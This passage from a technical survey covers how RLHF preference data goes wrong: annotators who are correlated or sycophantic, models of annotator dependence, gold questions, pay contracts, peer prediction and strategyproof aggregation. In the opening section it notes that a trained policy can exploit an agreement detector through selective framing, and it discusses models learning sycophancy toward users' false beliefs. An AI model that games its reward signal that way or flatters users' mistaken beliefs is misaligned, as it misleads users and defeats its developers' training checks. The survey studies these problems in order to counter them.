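If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 above every correcting one, $\lambda$ is 0.5. This penalty gives the policy closest to the ordinary trained policy among all those that agree with false beliefs no more than the starting model does. It doesn't reduce the starting model's existing sycophancy.

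The penalty requires an agreement detector and a way to tell which prompts contain false beliefs. Without the second, the penalty would also discourage agreement with users who are right. A policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing. The paper doesn't test the penalty but cites a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting a similar signal.

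### Strain as a possible shared cause

Working conditions might also bias many annotators in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distressing material could change what annotators prefer, for example by making an emotionally validating answer more appealing. Such an answer could become more appealing whether or not it endorses the user's beliefs.

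Suppose annotators choose a soothing answer over a more useful one 50% of the time when rested and 70% of the time when strained. If half the labels come from strained annotators, the soothing answer wins 60% of comparisons, which gives it a reward gap of 0.41. The average preference shifts this way even if annotators are strained at different times, their errors are uncorrelated, and the effective number of votes is high.

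Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with five predictions and a planned audit but no results yet. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who moderate harmful content, and much less concerns people who compare answers. Preference datasets often include timestamps but rarely record workload, breaks or what annotators saw earlier. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by giving the same people the same comparisons under different conditions.

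### Modeling the dependence

One remedy is to replace the product in the likelihood with a model in which annotators can err together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from statistical physics. With each vote $z_k$ coded as 0 or 1, it gives a set of votes the probability

$$P(z\mid y)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_k h_k^{(y)}z_k+\sum_{k<l}W_{kl}^{(y)}z_kz_l\Big)$$

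The terms $h_k$ describe each annotator's individual tendencies. A positive $W_{kl}$ makes annotators $k$ and $l$ more likely to vote 1 together, and if every $W_{kl}$ is zero, the annotators vote independently. If the $W_{kl}$ are the same for both true labels, the best decision is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundant agreement. If they differ, the pattern of agreement is also evidence about the label.

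In one of their examples with three annotators, label 1 has a probability of 3.8% under the true model for one set of votes, but 96.8% under a model that assumes independence, even though that model uses each annotator's exact rate of giving each label. The example shows how wrong the independence assumption can be on one item but not how often it matters, since that set of votes appears on only about one item in 400.

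The tests on real data are more informative. Six AI judges assessed whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct. On these three tasks, the most flexible Ising model was right 90%, 79% and 68% of the time, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that treated the judges as independent. The Ising model learned the dependence between judges without known answers, but it had 1,000 to 3,000 items that all six had labeled.

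Annotators in human preference datasets rarely overlap that much. MultiPref's 227 annotators form 25,651 pairs, and with four labels per comparison, two annotators share only two or three comparisons on average. If each comparison has a single label, no two annotators share any.

More overlap wouldn't show which group is right in the example with two accurate and three sycophantic annotators. Under a model of dependence, the labels are equally consistent with the majority being right and the other two sharing 40 mistakes, or the minority being right and the other three sharing 40 mistakes. This removes the independent model's false certainty, but identifying the accurate group requires other information.

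*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden factors that affect many judges' scores, such as an answer's quality or length. When scores are continuous, it assumes that the factor behind the strongest shared variation is quality. Across 12 benchmarks, the paper reports up to 26.8% less error than other ways of combining judges.

The assumption fails when a bias is more widespread than good judgment. Applying a simple version of the rule to the vote correlations in the example gives each sycophantic annotator twice the weight of an accurate one, so the factor labeled "quality" is mostly agreement with the user. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when the assumption is in doubt. Those ratings would have to come from people who don't share the bias.

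### When another opinion adds nothing

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, model the shared bias explicitly to decide when to stop asking for more opinions. For each label, their method tracks two unknowns together: whether the label is correct and whether a bias is influencing the reviewers. Let $c=1$ if the label is correct and $b=1$ if a bias in its favor is active. A reviewer supports the label with probability

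$$\sigma\big((2c-1)\,w+b\,m\big)$$

where $w$ is the reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong and $m$ is the strength of the bias.

With $w=1$ and $m=2$, reviewers support a correct label 73% of the time without the bias, and a wrong label 73% of the time with it. Suppose a label starts with a 60% chance of being correct, the bias has a 30% chance of being active, and 15 of 20 reviewers support the label. A model that ignores the bias gives the label a more than 99.99% chance of being correct. The joint model gives it about 78%, and more reviews of the same kind would keep it near that value.

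We need evidence that the bias affects differently from the reviews, which a fresh label from someone who hasn't seen the first one may provide. The method also needs a list of possible biases, signs of when each might apply and estimates of their strength. In the method's simulations, these were known exactly, and tracking the two unknowns together reduced the combined loss from errors and reviews by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking them separately.

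### Naming the irrelevant feature

FactorBT, the model of Bugakova and colleagues, also needs a list of biases, but it can learn from ordinary comparisons how strongly each annotator reacts to them. It gives annotator $k$ the choice probability

$$P(k\text{ prefers }i\text{ to }j)=c_k\,\sigma(d)+(1-c_k)\,\sigma(\mathbf{x}^\top\mathbf{v}_k)$$

Here $c_k$ is the chance that the annotator actually compares the items, $\mathbf{x}$ lists the pair's irrelevant features, and $\mathbf{v}_k$ describes how the annotator reacts to them. To model sycophancy, we could set a feature to 1 if only the first answer agrees with the user, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise.

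This changes which explanation fits best in the five-annotator example. The table gives the log-likelihood of the labels on the 100 pairs, without constants. A value closer to zero means a better fit, and only values in the same row are comparable:

| Model | Sycophantic majority is right | Accurate minority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | −135 | −202 |
| Each group errs together | −67 | −67 |
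| Agreement is an irrelevant feature | −135 | 0 |

When agreement is listed as an irrelevant feature, the model can explain the three sycophantic annotators' labels by their reaction to agreement and the two accurate annotators' labels by the scores. If the scores followed agreement instead, the model could not explain why the two accurate annotators reject the agreeing answer on 40 pairs. Listing agreement as irrelevant therefore makes labels that seemed to support the wrong answer support the right one.

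The result depends on which features we declare irrelevant. If we listed accuracy instead of agreement, the same method would learn to reward agreement. Agreement isn't always irrelevant, since a grieving user may reasonably want support more than correction. FactorBT also needs the feature recorded for every comparison, so a person or a detector would have to label agreement. If all annotators were sycophantic, there would be no labels left to learn accuracy from.

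The published tests used simpler features, such as position on the screen and the look of a search page, and not all the results favored FactorBT. Crowd-BT appeared more stable than FactorBT when Bugakova and colleagues added equal numbers of spammers who always chose the left page and spammers who always favored one search engine.

### Trusted answers where the criteria conflict

A trusted answer helps most on a pair where the correct answer differs from the one most annotators choose. All five annotators look perfect on the 60 pairs where the user is right, so gold questions drawn from those pairs cannot distinguish reliable annotators from unreliable ones. The rule for making gold questions without experts, which keeps only pairs with at least 90% agreement, would select exactly those 60 pairs. Five gold questions drawn at random from all 100 pairs would have about a 7% chance of including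 none of the 40 disputed pairs.

Suppose an expert who is right 95% of the time checks some of the 40 disputed pairs and sides with the minority each time. If the model assumes that each group errs together, the two explanations start out equally likely, and every check multiplies the odds in favor of the minority by 19. Three checks raise them to almost 7,000 to 1. If the model assumes independent errors, the expert's answers have to overcome a factor of $10^{29}$ in favor of the majority, which takes about 23 checks. Trusted answers are therefore much more useful when the model accounts for dependence between annotators' errors.

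Using trusted answers only to estimate each annotator's accuracy can also fail. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time, and six sycophantic annotators are each right 60% of the time and always agree with one another. Even with the correct accuracies, a vote that treats the annotators as independent gives the six a total weight of 2.43, against 2.20 for the accurate annotator. If we instead count the six as one vote, the accurate annotator has an 86% chance of being right when they disagree. This may help explain why accuracy weights helped so little with the nine AI judges.

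Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate the judges' shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. Their automatic selector chose a plain majority vote on all eight factuality datasets they applied it to. Two of the available rules only change which pairs to keep, so they can discard a suspicious majority verdict but can't correct it.

Disputed pairs are easy to find when several annotators judge each pair and some of them resist the bias. If each pair has only one label, or if everyone shares the bias, developers have to create the conflict themselves. They can do this with factual questions like those Shapira and colleagues used, by taking a question with a known answer, adding a mistaken suggestion from the user, and asking annotators to compare an answer that accepts the suggestion with one that corrects it. A sycophantic annotator will tend to fail this kind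 of gold question. Such questions are harder to write about relationships or creative work, where there may be no known answer.

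## Strategic annotators

A strategic annotator chooses labels or effort to gain something, such as pay or influence on the trained model. Some want to save effort, some give the answer they expect the checker or the majority to give, and some want to steer the model toward their own views.

Dawid-Skene, Crowd-BT and the sensitivity models treat reliability as a fixed trait of each annotator. But annotators who want to save effort are only as careful as the pay scheme rewards them for being, and may work carefully only where someone checks. When annotators try to match an expected answer, their agreement shows how well they predict each other. Someone who wants to steer the model may label almost everything correctly and mislabel only the few comparisons they care about. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand how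 developers combine their labels, which makes data collection a problem of mechanism design, where developers must choose rules under which self-interested people still give useful answers.

### Effort as a choice

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges each comparison carefully with probability $q$ and otherwise flips a coin. BBQ uses the same formula, but here the annotator chooses $q$. For a payment $w$, the annotator's utility and the company's are

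$$U_{\text{annotator}} = G(w) - E(q), \qquad U_{\text{company}} = \mu(q) - w$$

Here $E(q)$ is the cost of effort, which rises faster as $q$ approaches 1, and $\mu(q)$ is the value of good labels to the company. The function $G$ flattens as pay rises, so the annotator is risk-averse and prefers a guaranteed payment to an uncertain one with the same average.

The company can't observe $q$, so it can't pay directly for the level it wants. Because an annotator could take the money and guess, the company has to base pay on checks.

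### Experts and repeated comparisons

One way to check is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons. The annotator then agrees with the expert with probability

$$\frac{1 + c\,q}{2}, \qquad c = \mathbb{E}\big[4\,(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)\big]$$

where $p$ and $p_e$ are the chances that a careful annotator and the expert prefer the first answer. If both would choose the same answer 75% of the time, $c$ is only 0.25. An annotator who is always careful then agrees with the expert on 62.5% of comparisons, and one who guesses on a fifth of them agrees on 60%. Telling these two apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take about 4,100 checks.

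Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated a best case, in which the tester knows the true preference probabilities. On three of four public datasets, the tester still needed 100 to 500 checked labels to bring the error down to a reasonable level. For an annotator who gives 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to check 10% to 50% of the week's labels.

They propose instead to repeat some comparisons and check whether annotators give the same answer, so nobody loses pay for disagreeing with an expert. The formula is the same, with $c = 1-\delta$, where $\delta/2$ is the chance that a careful annotator changes their answer. At $\delta = 0.02$, the value in their contract experiments, the careful annotator gives the same answer 99% of the time and the one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons does so 89% of the time. About 60 repeats are enough to tell them apart.

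Real annotators may be much less consistent. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, people repeated their own labels 74% of the time. Even if they were always careful, $\delta$ would be about 0.5, and the same test would need roughly 900 repeats. The items in that study were unusually contentious, so ordinary comparisons should need fewer repeats.

The formula also assumes that the chance of the two answers matching depends only on whether the annotator was careful the first time. If annotators decide separately each time whether to be careful, $q^2$ replaces $q$. Someone who guesses on a fifth of comparisons then repeats 81% of answers, and the company would conclude from the original formula that they guess on more than a third. Annotators can also save effort without guessing, for example by always picking the longer response, in which case their repeated answers always match.

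### Bonuses and the effort they buy

Suppose a batch of labels costs an annotator $10q^2$ dollars' worth of effort, the company wants $q = 0.9$, and the annotator could earn \$100 elsewhere. The company offers a linear contract, which consists of base pay plus an amount proportional to the share of checks passed. If the annotator cares only about average pay, the amount for passing every check has to be $2E'(q)/c$, which is $36/c$ dollars here. With 20 checks, the contract looks like this:

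| Check | Base pay | Extra for passing every check | Average pay | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats, $c = 0.98$ | \$73.53 | \$36.73 | \$108.10 | \$1.94 |
| Expert, $c = 0.25$ | \$19.90 | \$144.00 | \$108.10 | \$15.69 |

Both contracts produce the desired effort at the same average cost. But the weaker check makes pay depend much more on luck, and a risk-averse annotator will want extra money to accept that risk.

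Liu, Wang and colleagues show how quickly this extra cost shrinks as the number of checks $n$ grows. Compared with a company that can observe effort, the shortfall in the company's utility is of the order

$$\frac{1}{I n}\ \text{ for linear contracts}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{I n \log n}}\ \text{ for a bonus}, \qquad I = \frac{c^2}{1-c^2 q^2}$$

where $I$ is the information in one check. No contract of any kind improves on the linear rate. In the example, one repeat carries about 66 times as much information as one expert check.

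The bonus contract, which pays a fixed amount to anyone who passes enough checks, does worse because annotators adjust their effort to the cutoff. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that if effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging an annotator would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions. But as more questions make the test more precise, annotators can reduce their effort and still be nearly certain of the bonus.

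Suppose careful annotators get every gold question right, and the bonus requires 90% accuracy on them. With 100 gold questions, someone who guesses on 10% of comparisons earns the bonus 99% of the time. With 1,000 gold questions, they can guess on 15% and earn it 99.8% of the time. To keep effort the same, the company has to adjust the cutoff and the bonus as it adds gold questions.

Skilled and unskilled annotators may both end up just above the cutoff, so a reliability model's estimates reflect the contract more than the annotators' skill. If the company then changes the contract, the old estimates no longer apply.

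### What makes a good gold question

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for gold questions. The answer should be certain, because a wrong answer to a close comparison may be an honest preference. The questions should also look like the rest of the work, since otherwise annotators can recognize them and be careful only there.

To find such questions, they have a reward model select the comparisons where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%, and suggest that experts review the selection. They tested a Skywork reward model on six preference datasets. On most of them, the model agreed with the human label more than 90% of the time among the 10% of comparisons it was most certain about. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, because a small set is easier for annotators to game.

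They then tested two kinds of check with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants: gold questions chosen by the reward model, and explicit instructions, such as to select the first option. Annotators who passed all their checks were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than those who missed one, and this gap was larger for the disguised gold questions than for the instructions. The result shows that disguised questions are better at identifying good annotators, but not that they make anyone work harder.

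As calculated earlier for sensitivity models, very easy pairs provide little information about an annotator's coefficient. But they are ideal for detecting guessing, because a careful annotator almost never gets them wrong. A gold set of easy pairs designed to check effort is therefore a poor test of expertise. Using a reward model to select the gold pairs is also risky when the model shares a bias with the annotators, because it may be most certain about pairs that both get wrong.

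*Users as Annotators* (2025) avoids the need for expert answers by showing users responses from two models, one known to be better than the other. Users who tend to prefer the better model's response get more weight. This method satisfies the second criterion well, since every comparison looks alike. It does not satisfy the first well, because the better model doesn't always give the better answer, so judging one user takes many comparisons.

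### When agreement pays

According to Coyne, OpenAI used a "soft" cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers when selecting annotators for InstructGPT. A rule like this encourages people to guess what the researchers would say, which is a problem if developers want annotators' own views.

Paying for agreement with other annotators has a similar effect. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) illustrates this with product ratings. In the example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor, and good products satisfy 85% of buyers while poor ones satisfy 45%. A dissatisfied buyer concludes that the product is probably poor, but that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the system pays buyers for matching the next report, the dissatisfied buyer can expect to earn more by claiming to be satisfied.

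An annotator who notices an error in a fluent answer faces the same choice if most others are likely to miss it.

### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues' solution, peer prediction, pays people for how well their report predicts someone else's. The system uses rater $i$'s report $a_i$ to calculate the probability of each report that a second rater $j$ could give. It then pays according to the probability it had assigned to the report $a_j$ that rater $j$ actually gave:

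$$\text{pay} = \alpha \log P(a_j \mid a_i) + \beta$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ scale the payment and keep it positive. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the product example gives these scores:

| First buyer reports | Second reports "satisfied" | Second reports "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "Dissatisfied" | −0.62 | −0.78 |

A dissatisfied buyer expects the second report to be "satisfied" 54% of the time. An honest report therefore scores $0.54 \times (-0.62) + 0.46 \times (-0.78) = -0.69$ on average, while claiming to be satisfied scores −0.75. The false report matches more often, but it is penalized more when it doesn't. A satisfied buyer also scores higher by being honest, averaging −0.60 instead of −0.67 for a false report.

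Honesty is the best response if the second buyer is honest too, so it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Miller and colleagues assume that everyone shares initial beliefs about the product, and that the system knows these beliefs and how often each type of product satisfies people. Buyers' experiences must be independent given the type of product, and different experiences must lead to different predictions about the next buyer. The basic version also assumes that buyers care only about average pay.

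Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is everyone always reporting "satisfied", since no one gains by deviating. Each person then scores −0.34, well above the average of −0.63 for honest buyers, and the reports contain no information. If annotators all gave the same answer every time, Dawid-Skene would rate them as fully reliable because they agree perfectly.

The incentive to make an effort is also small. A buyer who reports "satisfied" without trying the product loses about 0.024 points on average compared with an honest buyer who tries it. A point would have to be worth more than \$4 to justify 10 cents' worth of effort, and the payment for a single report could then vary by almost \$4.

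Later methods for people who complete several tasks pay at least as much in the honest equilibrium as in any other. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) notes that these methods require tasks that are interchangeable beforehand. Comparisons aren't interchangeable, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. The paper's bonus-penalty payment uses this pattern. If A is better than B, A should beat a third answer C more often than B does. So an annotator who picks A over B receives a bonus when another annotator picks A over C, and a penalty when another picks B over C. Labels that ignore the answers earn nothing on average, because the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

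The method covers the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (November 2026) calls it well suited to sparse comparisons and develops a related payment for full rankings. But the method needs a third answer to the same prompt and other annotators' comparisons involving that answer, and most answers in reward modeling appear in only one comparison.

### Bayesian truth serum

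Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the system to know people's initial beliefs. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. Each answer $k$ then earns an information score of

$$\log \frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of respondents who gave the answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. The score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

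Suppose 40% of annotators prefer a thorough answer and predict that 35% of people will. The other 60% prefer a brief answer and predict that only 20% will choose the thorough one. The geometric mean of the predictions for the thorough answer is 25%, so choosing it earns $\log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47$. Choosing the brief answer earns −0.20. Pay based on agreement would have favored the majority, but here the minority earns more because its view was more common than predicted.

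The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about others' opinions. Someone who prefers thorough answers expects that preference to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so expects to score best by reporting it. Truth-telling is an equilibrium if respondents start with shared beliefs, update them correctly, and expect everyone else to update correctly and answer honestly. The original version also needs a large group, far larger than a preference dataset with one to four labels per pair provides. Asking for a prediction also adds work to every comparison.

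Both methods reward annotators for reporting their opinions truthfully, but those opinions may be wrong. For example, annotators who sincerely prefer flattering answers would be paid for saying so.

### Steering the trained model

Some annotators care about the trained model more than about their pay. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study $k$ annotators who each have their own reward function and want the final policy to score well on it. An algorithm is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by labeling according to false preferences, whatever labels the others give:

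$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

Here $J_i$ is annotator $i$'s utility from the policy, $D_i^*$ contains their honest labels, $\tilde D_i$ contains any other labels they might give, and $D_{-i}$ is everyone else's data. This requirement is stronger than the equilibrium in peer prediction, where honesty is an annotator's best strategy only if others are honest.

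Kleine Buening and colleagues show with a small example that maximizing total utility isn't strategyproof. Two annotators each value a different feature of the answers, and two policies are available:

| | Utility for annotator 1 | Utility for annotator 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Policy B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest labels, the algorithm picks policy A. If annotator 1 labels as though they disliked the feature that annotator 2 values, annotator 1's apparent utility from A falls to 0. The total apparent utility of A is then 0.50, so the algorithm picks B. Annotator 1's real utility rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and annotator 2's falls to 0. The same kind of misreporting can also manipulate a method that maximizes the utility of the worst-off annotator.

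In the worst case, one strategic annotator can reduce total utility from near its maximum to almost zero. In the example used to show this, the other annotators all have weak preferences, so one very strong report outweighs all of theirs combined.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that annotators always benefit from exaggerating their preferences in ordinary RLHF, where the algorithm doesn't use annotator identities. With binary labels, annotators exaggerate by choosing their preferred answer more consistently. An honest annotator with a reward gap of 1 would choose the preferred answer 73% of the time, but an annotator who exaggerates that gap to 3 would choose it 95% of the time. A sensitivity model would give the exaggerating annotator a coefficient of 3, which would look like unusually good judgment.

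### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof algorithm may lose at least a share $(k-1)/k$ of the best achievable utility, where $k$ is the number of annotators. With ten annotators, it can't guarantee more than a tenth of that utility.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If a deterministic voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and nobody can gain by voting dishonestly, one voter must decide every result. Suppose there are ten voters, and the deciding voter values answer A at 1 and answer B at just under 1, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at almost 1. The rule picks A, for a total value of 1, although B would have given nearly 10. The bound also applies to random rules.

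To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each reward is a weighted sum of known features and that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Their method fits a separate set of weights to each annotator's labels and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the fitted weights are uncertain, it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across every combination of weights that is plausible given the data.

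Suppose five annotators give brevity weights of 2, 1, 0.5, −1 and −1.5. The average is 0.2 and the median is 0.5, so both favor brief answers. If the last annotator exaggerates and reports −10, the average falls to −1.5 and a policy trained on it would favor long answers, but the median stays at 0.5. That annotator could move the median only by reporting a weight above 0.5, which would raise it further from the annotator's true preference.

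With exact weights, the method is fully strategyproof. When the weights have to be estimated from $n$ comparisons per annotator, the possible gain from lying is at most of the order $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa_i$ is larger when annotator $i$'s comparisons say little about some of the possible policies. The loss in average utility is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^*\, k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

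where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the data cover the best policy. The second term is demanding. With MultiPref's 227 annotators and only ten features, $k^2 d$ is about 515,000, and each annotator would need far more comparisons than that for the bound to be small if $\kappa^*$ is near 1. MultiPref's annotators gave about 184 each.

The first term depends on the median approaching the average as the number of annotators grows. This happens if preferences are spread symmetrically, but the stated assumptions also allow skewed ones. In the earlier example of a mild majority for brief answers and a strong minority against them, the average gap is −1.5, but the median stays at 1.79 regardless of the number of annotators. It is also doubtful that features are independent in language, since an answer can't become much shorter and cover more material at the same time.

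### Trust as a source of influence

Reliability weighting gives more influence to annotators with better records. In a Dawid-Skene vote, an annotator with 99% accuracy has a weight of 4.60 and can overrule three annotators with 80% accuracy, whose combined weight is 4.16. This limits the effect of careless annotators, but it also lets someone gain influence by being accurate on most comparisons and then use it on the few they care about. The median prevents this by giving everyone one vote per feature, though guessers then have as much influence as experts.

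An average reliability score can't reveal errors that are confined to a few comparisons. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons, 20 of them on one subject, and gets all 20 wrong and everything else right:

| | Comparisons | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Everything else | 980 | 980 | 100% |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |

A strategic annotator who mislabels every comparison on one subject, but only 2% of comparisons overall, has an overall score of 98% and a weight of 3.89. On that subject, their vote overrules two honest annotators who are each 80% accurate. An annotator who made the same number of errors at random would have the same score but would get, on average, fewer than one of the subject's 20 comparisons wrong.

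Gold questions drawn at random are not much help in detecting an annotator who deliberately mislabels one subject. If that subject makes up 2% of the questions, there is a 36% chance that a set of 50 gold questions includes none on it, and a single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Ten gold questions on that subject alone would be much more informative, because an annotator with 98% accuracy on every subject would miss two or more of them less than 2% of the time.

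Developers can therefore place gold questions on every subject where errors would do serious harm, and estimate reliability separately for each one. They can also assign comparisons at random, limit how many labels one person gives on a subject, and cap the weights. Capping estimated accuracy at 90%, for example, limits a weight to 2.20, so two annotators with 80% accuracy can outvote any other annotator. To measure how much one person changes the scores on a sensitive subject, developers can compare reward models trained with and without that person's labels.

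Separate estimates work only if the categories are narrow enough. If developers group the 20 mislabeled comparisons with 180 correct ones, the annotator scores 90% on the group and still looks reliable. For the most sensitive subjects, it is safer to have several people label each comparison independently and to send disagreements to an expert, whatever the annotators' scores.
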